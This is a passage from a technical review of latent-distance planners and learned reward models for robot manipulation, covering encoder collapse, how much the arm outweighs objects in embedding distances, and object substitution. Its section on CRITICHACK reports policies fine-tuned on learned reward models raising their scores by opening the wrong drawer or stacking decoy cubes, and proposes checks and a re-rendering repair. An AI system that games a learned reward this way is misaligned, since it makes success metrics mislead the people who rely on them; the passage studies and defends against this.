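The first is the error in predicting the next embedding. The second, SIGReg, spreads embeddings out to prevent collapse, where every image gets the same embedding. If the encoder leaves out the pusher and the objects, the embedding hardly changes from one frame to the next, so the predictor can copy it forward with almost no error. If the encoder includes the pusher, the predictor has to predict where it moves and will sometimes be wrong. Any property that differs between scenes can provide the spread SIGReg requires, whether or not the planner can use it. The positions of the coloured zones might be enough. Toso and colleagues describe the same bias towards "slow features", which are easy to predict because they barely change.

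Objects are harder for an encoder to leave out in Push-T, where the block moved 27 pixels in 25 random steps. A typical SLIM object moved about 1 pixel, because SLIM's small pusher rarely hits anything. Strohm and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the game. When they doubled the objects' radius, LeWM still failed in all 400 trials. They also made the objects lighter and less damped and the pusher larger and faster, so that 1.10% or 1.65% of the image changed per step instead of about 0.35%. The embedding then responded to actions again, and success rose to 10% and 53%, respectively. Success depended mainly on how much of the image responded to actions, which larger objects alone didn't change.

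With an encoder like this, the planner would not substitute another object for a missing one. Moving a substitute into place would change the cost as little as any other action would, so the planner would act more or less at random.

### Repairing the encoder with inverse dynamics

Strohm and colleagues fixed most of this by adding one more task to the training. A small network, h, receives two consecutive embeddings and has to work out which action the agent took between them, with the loss

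||h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t||²

This is called inverse dynamics because it infers the action from its outcome. The action shows up in the images mainly as movement of the pusher, so the network h cannot recover the action if the encoder omits the pusher. It must also recover the action when the second embedding is the world model's prediction. After training, h is no longer needed, and planning works as before.

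With this loss, a probe could locate the pusher to within 8.5 pixels and the objects to within 15, about the radius of an object. Average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. The planner solved 99% of easy scenes, 24% of medium, 16% of hard and none of the very hard ones. The medium result is weak evidence of deliberate pushing, because a policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one well-chosen direction solves 20% of those scenes. The same policy solves no hard scenes, so the planner's 16% there indicates deliberate pushing.

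Several controls support the explanation. When the team shuffled the actions so they no longer matched the images, success stayed at 0.002. Applying the loss only to the encoder's own embeddings gave a success rate of 0.30, while applying it only to the predictor's output gave 0.01. Replacing LeWM's encoder with a frozen DINOv2 gave 0.05 without the new loss and 0.16 with it. This version compressed DINOv2's output to 192 numbers, so these results can't be used to judge DINO-WM. The repair also depends on the encoder's size. With a larger encoder and the same number of training epochs, success was only 0.03, and the error in locating objects grew to 72 pixels.

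The inverse-dynamics loss does not directly require the encoder to keep information about the objects, since the action mostly determines where the pusher goes. Strohm and colleagues therefore report as an empirical finding that object positions can be recovered. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced SIGReg with inverse dynamics and got 83% success on Push-T, below LeWM's published 96%. Success reached 98% when they also trained the embeddings to match the measured physical state.

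Colour can also be lost, because a blue mug responds to a push in the same way as a red one and the action therefore doesn't show which is on the table. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the action from only the difference between consecutive embeddings, which raised success at moving a cube from 64% to 79%. Any part of the embedding that stays constant between frames, as a mug's colour might, cancels out of that difference. Colour can still survive when training doesn't require it. On SLIM's repaired encoder, a separate language module steered to the zone named by colour even after the experimenters had swapped it with a decoy.

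### Lazy encoders and supervised positions

An encoder can also keep one object and lose another. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM on a game in which a white ball bounces by itself and the agent has to steer a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. They compared the distance between the embeddings of two images with the distance between a ball's positions in them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation, was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly 0 for the red one. They call such an encoder "lazy" because its embeddings vary enough to satisfy SIGReg but reflect only what helps to reduce the prediction error.

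This is a serious fault for a planner, because a scene with the white ball in the right place could score well wherever the red one is. With the goal four steps away, LeWM reached the target in 1.1% of trials. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network that had to recover each ball's bounding box (its position and size) from the embedding. Success rose to 92.4%, and the correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43. With six bouncing balls instead of one, success rose less, from 1.9% to 67.2%.

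The correlation is less conclusive than the probes on SLIM, because an embedding can contain a ball's position even if the overall distances between embeddings don't reflect it. In the same paper, the correlations were close to zero on the reaching and cube tasks, yet LeWM succeeded in 85% and 66% of trials. The evidence is stronger on the ball task, which combined a near-zero correlation with near-total failure and a successful repair.

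Bounding boxes record neither colour nor kind, so training an encoder on them may or may not help it tell a stand-in from the real object, depending on how the targets are built. Zhu and colleagues add up the targets of identical-looking objects, so swapping two of them doesn't change the sum. If the red and blue mugs were treated this way, a blue mug at A would give the same target as a red mug of the same size at A. For objects that look different, the paper mentions the option of separate entries in the target. If each mug's box had its own entry, the encoder would have to distinguish the mugs to fill in the right one.

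### Object-centric encoders

Object-centric encoders produce a separate vector, often called a slot, for each object they find in the image. This helps with attribute binding because the same vector can encode both "red" and "mug". A scene with a red mug and a blue bowl then has a different set of vectors from one with a blue mug and a red bowl. The planning results in *Slot-JEPA* suggest that this structure also helps with reachable goals.

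An encoder that gives each object its own vector doesn't rule out object substitution. To measure the distance to a goal, the planner has to pair the vectors in the goal image with those in the scene. If the red mug is missing from the scene, the planner may pair its vector with the blue mug's, which matches in kind but differs in colour and position. Moving the blue mug to the red mug's place removes the difference in position. Whether this lowers the total distance depends on whether the goal image also shows the blue mug, and on the penalty for leaving a vector unpaired.

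The table lists the look-alike that each encoder seems most likely to confuse with the goal. None of the evidence comes from a planner whose goal object was missing.

| Encoder | Likely look-alike | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Another object with similar colours in the right place | Follows from how the distance works |
| Autoencoders | The right background with a small object missing or misplaced | Weak: an argument from the training objective, with indirect support from Kording |
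| DINOv2, patch features | The same kind of object in another colour | Weak: inferred from the training and from Singal's results within single images |
| DINO, pooled | The right objects in the wrong places | Moderate: planning results from Zhou and colleagues on reachable goals |
| CLIP and SigLIP | The right objects and colours, wrongly combined | Good for CLIP when comparing images with text, weak for images with images; SigLIP by analogy |
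| V-JEPA 2 | An object slightly out of place or with a different outline | Weak: a conjecture by Terver and colleagues |
| LeWM, when little of the image responds to actions | Almost any arrangement of the objects | Strong, but from one simulated benchmark, by Strohm and colleagues |
| LeWM with inverse dynamics or bounding boxes | A different object in the right position | Mixed: tests show better position information; confusion between objects is an inference |
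| Object-centric encoders | An object of the same kind in the missing one's place | Weak: an argument from how the vectors are paired |

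## How much the arm, the layout and the object count in the distance

On SLIM, LeWM's encoder lost the objects completely. An encoder can also record an object accurately but give it almost no weight in the distance. A probe can amplify a faint signal until it is useful, but the planner sums the squared differences between embeddings without rescaling them. A property that barely changes the embedding therefore has little effect on which plan the planner chooses, and the planner mostly matches the rest of the picture.

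Hu and colleagues call this weight metric leverage. Take the embeddings of two scenes drawn at random from the recordings, and measure the gap between them along one direction j of the embedding space. The metric leverage of that direction is the average squared gap:

E[(c_j − c_j′)²] = 2λ_j

where c_j and c_j′ are the two embeddings' coordinates along the direction, and λ_j is the variance of that coordinate across scenes. The directions are the principal components, which are at right angles, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps. Dividing λ_j by the sum of all the variances gives the direction's share of the average squared distance.

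Hu and colleagues prove that a property can be perfectly decodable and still have almost no leverage. Their construction needs only two coordinates. Suppose the first is the arm's pose, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is the mug's position, measured in standard deviations and multiplied by 0.1. A probe recovers the mug's position exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10. But the arm's leverage is 2 and the mug's is 0.02, about 1% of the total. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between squared embedding distance and squared distance between mug positions is only 0.01.

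If the mug's deviation is multiplied by 0.1 before squaring and the arm's is not scaled, a scene with the arm exactly right and the mug two standard deviations out of place has a squared distance from the goal of 0.2² = 0.04. A scene with the mug exactly right and the arm 0.3 standard deviations off has a squared distance of 0.3² = 0.09, so the planner chooses the first.

If the goal is feasible, the weights don't change which scene is best, because a scene where both the arm and the mug match the goal has a distance of zero whatever the weights are. The weights matter when that scene doesn't exist or the search can't find it. They also matter when predictions are imperfect, because errors in predicting the arm can easily hide an improvement of 0.04.

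How much the arm, the layout or the object counts in the distance depends on the recordings as well as the encoder. If the mug rarely moved in the recordings, its coordinate has little variance, even if the embedding changes a lot when the mug does move.

Hu and colleagues also measured how well embedding distances track distances in "task state", a list of positions and angles read from the simulator. The rank correlation for LeWM was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on the cube task, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. Yet a linear probe on LeWM's embedding accounted for about 99% of the variation in the cube's position. The task state also describes the robot, and in the cube task six of its nine numbers describe the gripper, so these correlations don't show that the embedding distance gives little weight to the object in particular.

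### Five centimetres of hand against a failed task

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) moved the arm and the object independently to separate their effects on the distance. They used eleven tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and pushes things around a table, and placed the arm and the object in 30 configurations per task. They measured how far the embedding moved when only the hand shifted by 5 cm, and divided that by how far it moved when only the object was displaced from its target, to the limit for success. A ratio above 1 means that a 5 cm error in the hand's position adds more to the distance than an object at the edge of failure does.

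Two of the tasks only require the arm to reach a position. In the nine tasks with an object, the ratios were as follows:

| What the distance compares | Hand shift relative to object error |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | roughly 2 to 14 |
| CLIP | 1.0 for sliding a plate, 1.9 to 16 for the other eight |

With learned features, the arm still counts for more in the distance than the object does, but generally by less than with raw pixels. The ratios would have been smaller if the hand had shifted less than 5 cm, but a planner has to move the hand much more than that to fetch most things on a table.

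The arm's size explains much of this. In real pairs of start and goal images, patches showing the robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance. The object and the background together accounted for the remaining 21% to 28%. The same DINOv2 features still contained the object's position, which a linear readout recovered with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, depending on the task.

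### Failure with perfect predictions

Sakib and colleagues then tested a planner that chooses actions using this distance. They took a Meta-World planner released by Terver and colleagues, which uses DINOv2 patch features, and replaced its world model with a copy of the simulator, as You and colleagues did with LeWM. The planner succeeded in none of the 72 episodes, 12 for each of six object tasks.

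The predictions were exact, so prediction errors cannot explain the failures. The search could also control the arm. With the same distance, the planner reached a position around a wall in 96% of trials and closed a drawer in 100%. It probably moved the arm to its pose in the goal image and left it there. As in the mug example, a plan that moves the object scores better than staying still only if the arm also returns to that pose before the plan ends.

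All of these goals were feasible, so completing the task would still have brought the distance to zero. The result therefore shows that a planner minimizing this distance can get stuck in a scene that matches the goal's arm but not its object. It doesn't show that such a scene is the nearest attainable one. If the object were missing, the planner would presumably get stuck in the same way, and even a better search couldn't find a scene at zero distance.

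### Nearby targets and a learned progress score

Sakib and colleagues tried two fixes, again with the simulator making the predictions. The first kept the distance and the search the same but replaced the final photograph with a frame from 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. The planner then solved 65 of the 72 episodes. It solved 6 of the 12 episodes of pushing an object to a target, and all but one of the episodes in the other five tasks.

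This worked because the arm and the object move together in the recording. If the hand follows the recorded poses closely enough, it pushes the button or pulls the drawer on the way, even if the distance depends mostly on the hand. Each new target shows the hand a little further along the route, so the planner no longer has to move away from a good match to do the task. However, the planner needed a demonstration of the same episode it was trying to solve, so Sakib and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound.

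With the same fix, the arm might mime the whole task if the object were missing, because it could match the recorded poses with an empty grip and only a small part of the distance depends on the object. This is only an inference, since nobody removed an object in this experiment.

The second fix was a learned progress score, also computed from the frozen DINOv2 features. Before contact, it measures how far the hand is from the object, and after contact, how far the object is from its target. It therefore rewards the hand for leaving its pictured pose. After two rounds of training on scenes the planner had visited, average success rose to 68%. Between the first and second rounds, success at pressing a button rose from 25% to 83%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25%.

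Correcting the distance wasn't enough when the researchers went back from the simulator to the learned world model. Success with the progress score fell to nearly zero because the predicted embeddings didn't capture the fine details of contact. They also tested a score that estimates the time needed to get from the current scene to the goal, but it solved none of the six tasks, apparently because the arm's travel time dominated the estimate.

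### On Push-T, the block outweighs the pusher

The results on Push-T are nearly the opposite. Bhosikar and colleagues took 4,000 scenes, changed one thing in each and measured how far LeWM's embedding moved. Shifting the block by one pixel, in an image 224 pixels wide, moved the embedding by 0.82, compared with 0.28 for the same shift of the pusher.

They also ran a swap test, copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into an unrelated one. The squared distance between the altered scene and its original was, on average, 99% of the squared distance between the two unrelated scenes. Copying only the block's position gave 90%, only its angle 61%, and only the pusher's position 44%.

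These percentages add up to more than 100 because the distance levels off. Moving the block by 16 pixels takes the embedding 59% of the way to the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels takes it 88% of the way. After a large change to the block, moving the pusher can add little more distance, so the 99% doesn't mean that the pusher accounts for only 1%. The one-pixel test is a better guide to small corrections near the goal, where the block still counts about three times as much as the pusher.

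The difference from Meta-World is probably largely due to what fills the image. Push-T's pusher is a small disc and its block is large, whereas Meta-World's arm covers half the picture. The encoders also differ, since LeWM learned its features from Push-T recordings alone. If the object were missing, the distance in Meta-World might therefore mainly reward matching the arm's pose, while in Push-T it might strongly reward putting something block-like in the block's place, if one were available.

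### Why the correlation was only 0.13

The swap test seems at first to contradict the correlation of 0.13 from Hu and colleagues. If the block dominates the distance, scenes should be close together when their block poses are similar and far apart when they differ.

Most random pairs of scenes are too far apart for this to show up in a correlation. Bhosikar and colleagues compared 6.3 million pairs, in which the blocks were typically 51 pixels apart, well past the point where the distance levels off. The rank correlation across all pairs was 0.16, close to the original figure. It was 0.57 among the closest 0.1% of pairs, 0.41 among the closest 5%, and 0.11 among the remaining 95%.

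Both measurements can therefore be right. The block strongly affects the distance when it is near its target, but once the block is far away, the distance hardly indicates how far away it is. The 0.13 also doesn't separate the block from the pusher, because two of the six numbers in the Push-T task state are the pusher's position.

The Push-T results of Sakib and colleagues fit this account. They tested how often LeWM's distance correctly identified which of two scenes had the block closer to its goal pose. It was right 80% of the time near the goal but only 50% and 53% of the time farther out, which is about chance. They attribute the low overall accuracy of 54% to the moving pusher dominating the changes in the image.

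That explanation can be partly right even though the block changes the embedding more per pixel. If the changes stay roughly proportional to distance, a pusher that travels 30 pixels while nudging the block by 8 shifts the embedding by about 8.4 through its own motion and 6.6 through the block's. The pusher can then contribute more to the difference between two plans because it moves farther.

### Changing what the distance measures

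Hu and colleagues' remedy, called SCALE, retrains LeWM so that distances between embeddings follow distances in the task state. It adds one term to the training objective:

L = 1 − corr(||z_i − z_j||², ||q_i − q_j||²)

where z_i and z_j are the embeddings of two frames, q_i and q_j are their task states, and the correlation runs over several thousand pairs of frames. The term is zero when the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated. Training needs the simulator's true positions, but planning afterwards needs only images and takes no longer than before.

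On Push-T, the rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.77. Planning improved much less. Average success over five search budgets rose from 70.7% to 73.1% with the cross-entropy method, and from 63.9% to 68.3% with a more sample-efficient version. The small gains would make sense if the distance already worked well near the goal, because the goals in these tests were only 25 steps away. The largest gains were in the two-room task, at 11.7 and 10.2 percentage points.

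A control experiment weakens the case that distance alone explains the gains. Hu and colleagues trained another version of LeWM with the same state information, but had a small extra network predict the state from the embedding. The state could then be decoded accurately, but the correlation on Push-T stayed at 0.18. This version trailed SCALE on the other four tasks but beat it on Push-T, 74.3% to 69.1%. Despite its high correlation, DINO-WM wasn't the better planner on Push-T. It averaged 56.5% with the cross-entropy method, and its prediction errors were about eight times LeWM's.

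SCALE also gives the object no special weight. It rescales every number in the task state to have the same variance, so each contributes equally to the average squared state distance. Four of the six numbers in Push-T describe the block, but only three of the nine in the cube task describe the cube. The training target in the cube task is therefore a distance in which the gripper counts twice as much as the cube. Like a bounding box, the task state doesn't record an object's colour or kind.

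Other remedies leave the encoder alone and change how the planner uses its output. One, from You and colleagues, measures distance along chains of neighbouring embeddings instead of in a straight line. It did better than the straight line in the two-room task and on Push-T, and it also helped on the cube task. With goals 100 steps away, success on the cube task rose from 38% to 74% when the simulator made the predictions, and from 31% to 50% with learned predictions. The researchers suspect that contact remains a problem because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it.

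The links in these chains can also join scenes that no single action connects. When Sakib and colleagues rebuilt this method and tested it on Push-T, 65.9% of the links it followed moved the block by more than 15 pixels at once. The method succeeded in 11% of trials with goals 150 steps away. Their own planner, Graph Anchors, also links recorded frames, but uses the route through them to choose a nearby frame as the next target. It penalizes jumps from one recording to another, so the route mostly follows recorded pushes. Success on the same goals was 5% for plain LeWM, 30% for Graph Anchors without the penalty and 71% with it.

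None of these methods was designed to handle a missing object. A route through recorded frames still starts from the frames that look most like the current scene, even if all of them contain an object that is no longer there.

### Colour, layout and human judgements of similarity

If the arm and the background account for most of the distance, a scene can score well if large areas are roughly the right colour and in the right places. In the mug example, the mug covers 6 of the 256 patches, or about 2% of the image.

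Sakib and colleagues provide some evidence that learned distances can be no better than a simple pixel comparison. They compared a 32 by 32 grid of each image's average colours with DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM, testing how often each could identify which of two neighbouring positions in a maze was closer to the goal. One short move from the goal, all six were right 85% to 98% of the time. Six moves away, they were right only 52% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a larger maze, the colour grid scored 59% at six moves and a fully trained LeWM scored 57%.

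Only the ball's position changes in these mazes, so recognising objects can't improve an encoder's score. The result therefore doesn't show that the encoders respond only to colour and layout, but it does show that recognising objects doesn't help them judge progress around a wall.

Research on human judgements of similarity suggests that deep features can capture more than colour and texture. In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. Distances between deep network features matched people's answers better than older formulas based on pixels and local structure did. In *DreamSim* (2023), Stephanie Fu, Netanel Tamir and colleagues asked a similar question about whole images that differed in layout, pose and content, then tuned a combination of existing encoders, including DINO and CLIP, to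 match the answers. The resulting measure depended heavily on foreground objects and what they were, but was also sensitive to colour and layout.

A similar weighting problem appears when networks and people judge which objects are alike. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how networks and people pick the odd one out of three objects. Applying a learned linear transformation to a network's features brought its choices substantially closer to people's. Much of the relevant information was already in the features but was weighted wrongly for matching people's choices.

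A distance that agrees with human similarity judgements would not necessarily make a good planning cost, though, because those judgements measure whether two scenes look alike, not whether the goal has been reached. Most people would probably say that two photographs of a kitchen table look alike even if the mug were blue in one and red in the other. But they would say no if asked whether the photograph with the blue mug shows the red mug in the corner.

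### The arm in early pixel-based planners

Robotics researchers ran into the problem before they used today's encoders. In 2017, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine built a planner that predicted future video frames. The user marked a point on an object and the place where it should go, rather than supplying a goal photograph. The planner tracked where that point moved in its predictions, so the arm's final pose didn't affect the score. According to You and colleagues, the observation that large objects such as the arm dominate pixel distances comes from Frederik Ebert and colleagues, who worked on the same line of planners in 2018.

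The same year, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, proposed replacing the distance with a classifier that judges whether a task is complete. They trained it on images of success and failure from many tasks, so that it could learn a new task from five images of success. If the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, the classifier should learn that their relative position matters and the robot's pose doesn't. They compared this approach with distances between raw pixels and between an autoencoder's embeddings, using the closest of the five images as the goal. They expected the autoencoder to do better than pixels, but pointed out that neither method can learn to ignore what varies from one success to another.

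The classifier's output was not always reliable enough to use directly as a score, so Xie and colleagues gave the robot no reward unless the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. They chose the threshold using a separate set of tasks.

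## Moving the wrong object into place

No published experiment appears to have shown a latent-distance planner a photograph of a red mug, removed the mug, and recorded what the arm does with the blue one that remains. Researchers have instead counted how often robots handle the wrong object while the right one is within reach, and a few have removed an object that an instruction names. The closest measurements are in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots in simulation to open drawers and stack cubes. All the tasks were feasible and the goals were sentences rather than images, so the results bear on object substitution only indirectly. But *CRITICHACK* also gives a rule for when wrong-object failures become more common, and the rule covers goals that have become impossible.

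### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward model is a network that takes an instruction and camera frames of a robot, and outputs a score for how well the robot followed the instruction. Engineers use these scores to fine-tune policies, the networks that turn camera images into arm movements, because judging every attempt by hand would take too long. Luo and colleagues tested two recent reward models. Robometer takes eight frames of a run and outputs the probability that the task is complete in the last one. RoboReward-8B grades a run from 1 to 5, and Luo and colleagues rescaled these grades to between 0 and 1.

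In the drawer task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and a run succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open and doesn't complete the task, the run counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward model receives only the frames, while the simulator records which drawer moved.

The initial policy had learned from demonstrations alone. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it over 5,040 practice runs to raise its score, and tested it again from the same 512 starting points. As a control, they repeated the training with the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

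| Score used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

These are averages over five training runs each for Robometer and the simulator's measure, and three for RoboReward-8B. Everything but the score was the same, so the score accounts for the difference. Someone tracking only the success rate under Robometer would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and had no reason to worry.

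In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the extra wrong-object failures came mostly from runs that had previously opened neither drawer far enough. They started from another policy, which had already had some training against learned rewards, and compared each test run before and after five trainings with Robometer. Of the runs that had opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly made the policy better at opening a drawer, whether or not it was the correct one.

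The effect carried over to a real Franka arm and a matching cabinet without further training. Over 120 trials each, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% with the Robometer-trained policies, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. The size of this 14.2-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% with the initial policy to 17.5% with Robometer training and 20.0% with training on the simulator's measure.

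### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before using a reward model, engineers usually check whether it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; random guessing gives .5. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's runs was .850, but it was only .539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

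The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as runs that never got a drawer moving. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of .914, so

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been about .76 even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. AUROC depends less on wrong-object failures when a policy fumbles more often.

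Luo and colleagues also rescored stored runs with a different instruction. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below .02 for every outcome, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, runs that opened the top drawer averaged .60, while runs that opened the middle one averaged .75. The score depends on whether a drawer opened, and hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

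### When wrong-object failures multiply

Fine-tuning of this kind usually trades a higher score against staying close to the initial policy. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is a run's score, π₀ is the initial policy, KL measures how far the new policy has drifted from it, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has a known solution:

π(run) ∝ π₀(run) · e^(r/β)

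To get the new policy, multiply each run's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Optimisation is weak when β is large. In that case e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the frequency of an outcome c goes from p₀(c) to about

p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

where r̄_c is the mean score of runs with that outcome and r̄ is the mean over all runs. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score above success.

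On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean score of .64 and wrong-object failures .61. The mean over all runs was .32, so the other failures must have averaged about .18. Judging by the 302 and 189 converted runs, training moves probability from these failures to both higher-scoring outcomes.

Actual training isn't infinitely weak, so Luo and colleagues also reweighted the initial policy's runs until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Eight trainings produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The underestimate of wrong-object failures isn't surprising, because reweighting can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas fine-tuning can also create new ones.

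The overall mean is the right comparison for the drawers because a run that opens the wrong drawer can replace any other run. In cube stacking, however, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube beside the red one is either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it mostly picks a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, and the rule compares the scores of those two outcomes.

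Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the lower of the two spots in the camera's view. The right cube averaged .73 from the lower spot and .55 from the upper one, while the near-red decoy averaged .67 from the lower spot. Colour made a difference of .06 there, and position made a difference of .18. From scores like these, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

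| Arrangement | Predicted | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube in the upper spot, near-red decoy in the lower | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Red cube in the lower spot, near-red decoy in the upper | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube in the upper spot, decoy sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Training on true success removed the wrong stacks even in the top arrangement, so the task didn't force the error. In the bottom arrangement, Robometer gave stacked blue cubes very low scores. Because the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, the low scores for blue also eliminated the near-red mistakes. This suggests that including some decoys with clearly lower scores than the target could be an easy precaution when training on a learned score. It would only help a policy that, like this one, can't treat the decoys separately.

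### If the middle drawer were stuck

Luo and colleagues didn't test an impossible drawer, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose the middle drawer jams, so that no run can succeed. Successes were 17.2% of the initial runs and averaged .64, so they contributed .110 to the overall mean of .32. Without them, the mean of the remaining runs is

(.32 − .110) / (1 − .172) ≈ .25

Wrong-object failures still average .61, so their advantage over the mean grows from .29 to about .36. Under weak optimisation, their share of the runs, now 17%, would increase about a quarter faster than before and from a higher starting point. No successful runs remain, so none of the probability that the fumbled runs lose can go to success.

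This assumes that the remaining runs keep their scores and relative frequencies, but the robot would still sometimes go to the jammed drawer. If those attempts scored .18, like other failures, the mean would be .24 and the advantage .37. If Robometer scored tugging at the stuck handle as highly as opening the wrong drawer, the advantage would be about .30, almost the same as with a working drawer. Scores for a cabinet with no middle drawer would be harder to predict and might change completely, because the instruction would no longer refer to anything.

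A latent-distance planner picks the best-scoring plan it has found rather than shifting frequencies like this. The average failure therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it moves the wrong object into place only if the resulting scene scores better than every alternative it has found, including moving nothing.

Two of Luo and colleagues' results come closer to this situation. In one experiment, they froze the policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs, which produce somewhat different movements. Training with Robometer could then concentrate on the highest-scoring inputs. In one case, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 runs and successes fell from 12 to 4, so the success rate would at least have revealed the problem.

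They also ranked nearly 21,000 drawer runs by Robometer's score. Of the top 256, 156 were wrong-object failures and the other 100 were successes. If the middle drawer had been stuck and the other scores had stayed the same, a robot that kept only the best-scoring run would have chosen the wrong drawer. The policies that produced these runs had previously been trained against learned rewards, which may have made their wrong-object failures unusually convincing.

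Robometer's score isn't a distance to a photograph, though, and the two could rank the drawer outcomes differently. If the goal image shows the middle drawer open and the upper one at its starting position, pulling the upper drawer further adds a second mismatch without fixing the first. A patch-by-patch distance would be lower if the upper drawer were left alone, unless the camera angle makes one open drawer cover the other. Cubes are riskier because one cube can occupy another's place. If the red cube is gone and the photograph doesn't show the near-red cube, putting the near-red cube on the block should lower the distance, as putting the blue mug at A did.

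### Putting the other objects back

The rule needs only the initial policy's runs, so it can also serve as a check before training. A researcher labels the outcomes of those runs, scores them, and sees whether wrong-object failures score above the runs they could replace. The check was right in all nine comparisons that Luo and colleagues made, seven of which had answers recorded in advance, and it took at most 512 runs per comparison. On videos of the initial policy's 120 trials on the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged .59 against an overall mean of .10, so the check would have flagged the problem there too. Training more gently does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

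The repair changes the images that Robometer receives. After each run, the software restores the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting pose, and renders the frame again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show an arm beside an unchanged cabinet. Robometer then scores these frames with the usual instruction.

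This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, but lowered the mean score of successes only from .64 to .61. Training on the new score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as training on the simulator's own measure produced. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything back, the fault remained.

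A simpler rule would be to give no reward to a run that moves any unnamed object. They tried this on the drawers with a limit of 1 mm. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved further than that, so nearly all the successful runs lost their reward, and after training only 25 of 512 runs succeeded. Re-rendering undoes the nudge and keeps the credit for the open drawer.

The method needs a simulator, because nobody can rewind a real table and photograph it with one object returned to its place. It also requires a list of the objects involved in the task. A goal sentence names them, but a goal photograph shows everything on the table, so someone would have to specify which objects may move. With that information, the method should work against object substitution. The software would put the blue mug back at B before measuring the distance, so moving it to A would not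 reduce that distance. A latent-distance planner would need another way to do this, because its world model predicts embeddings, and most embeddings have no separate part for the blue mug.

### Wrong objects with a picture as the goal

Robots also make wrong-object errors when the goal is a picture. Bharadhwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robot Manipulation from Passive Human Videos*, trained a network on two-second clips of people working in kitchens. The network learned to predict the path of the person's hand from a clip's first frame and its last frame, which served as the goal image. A Franka arm followed the network's predictions in a lab with drawers, doors and bowls new to the network, and reached the pictured state in 37% of trials. About 40% of the failures were plausible movements that didn't match the picture, such as opening the bottom drawer when the goal image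 showed the top one open.

The goal image had some influence. In a scene with two drawers, the arm ended with the top drawer open in 1 of 10 trials without a goal image and in 3 of 10 with a goal image of that result, though these numbers are too small to support much more. The network outputs a path directly and doesn't minimise a distance, so when the arm opened the bottom drawer, it had probably failed to use the goal image, rather than settled on a state that scored well because it looked similar. All the pictured states were reachable.

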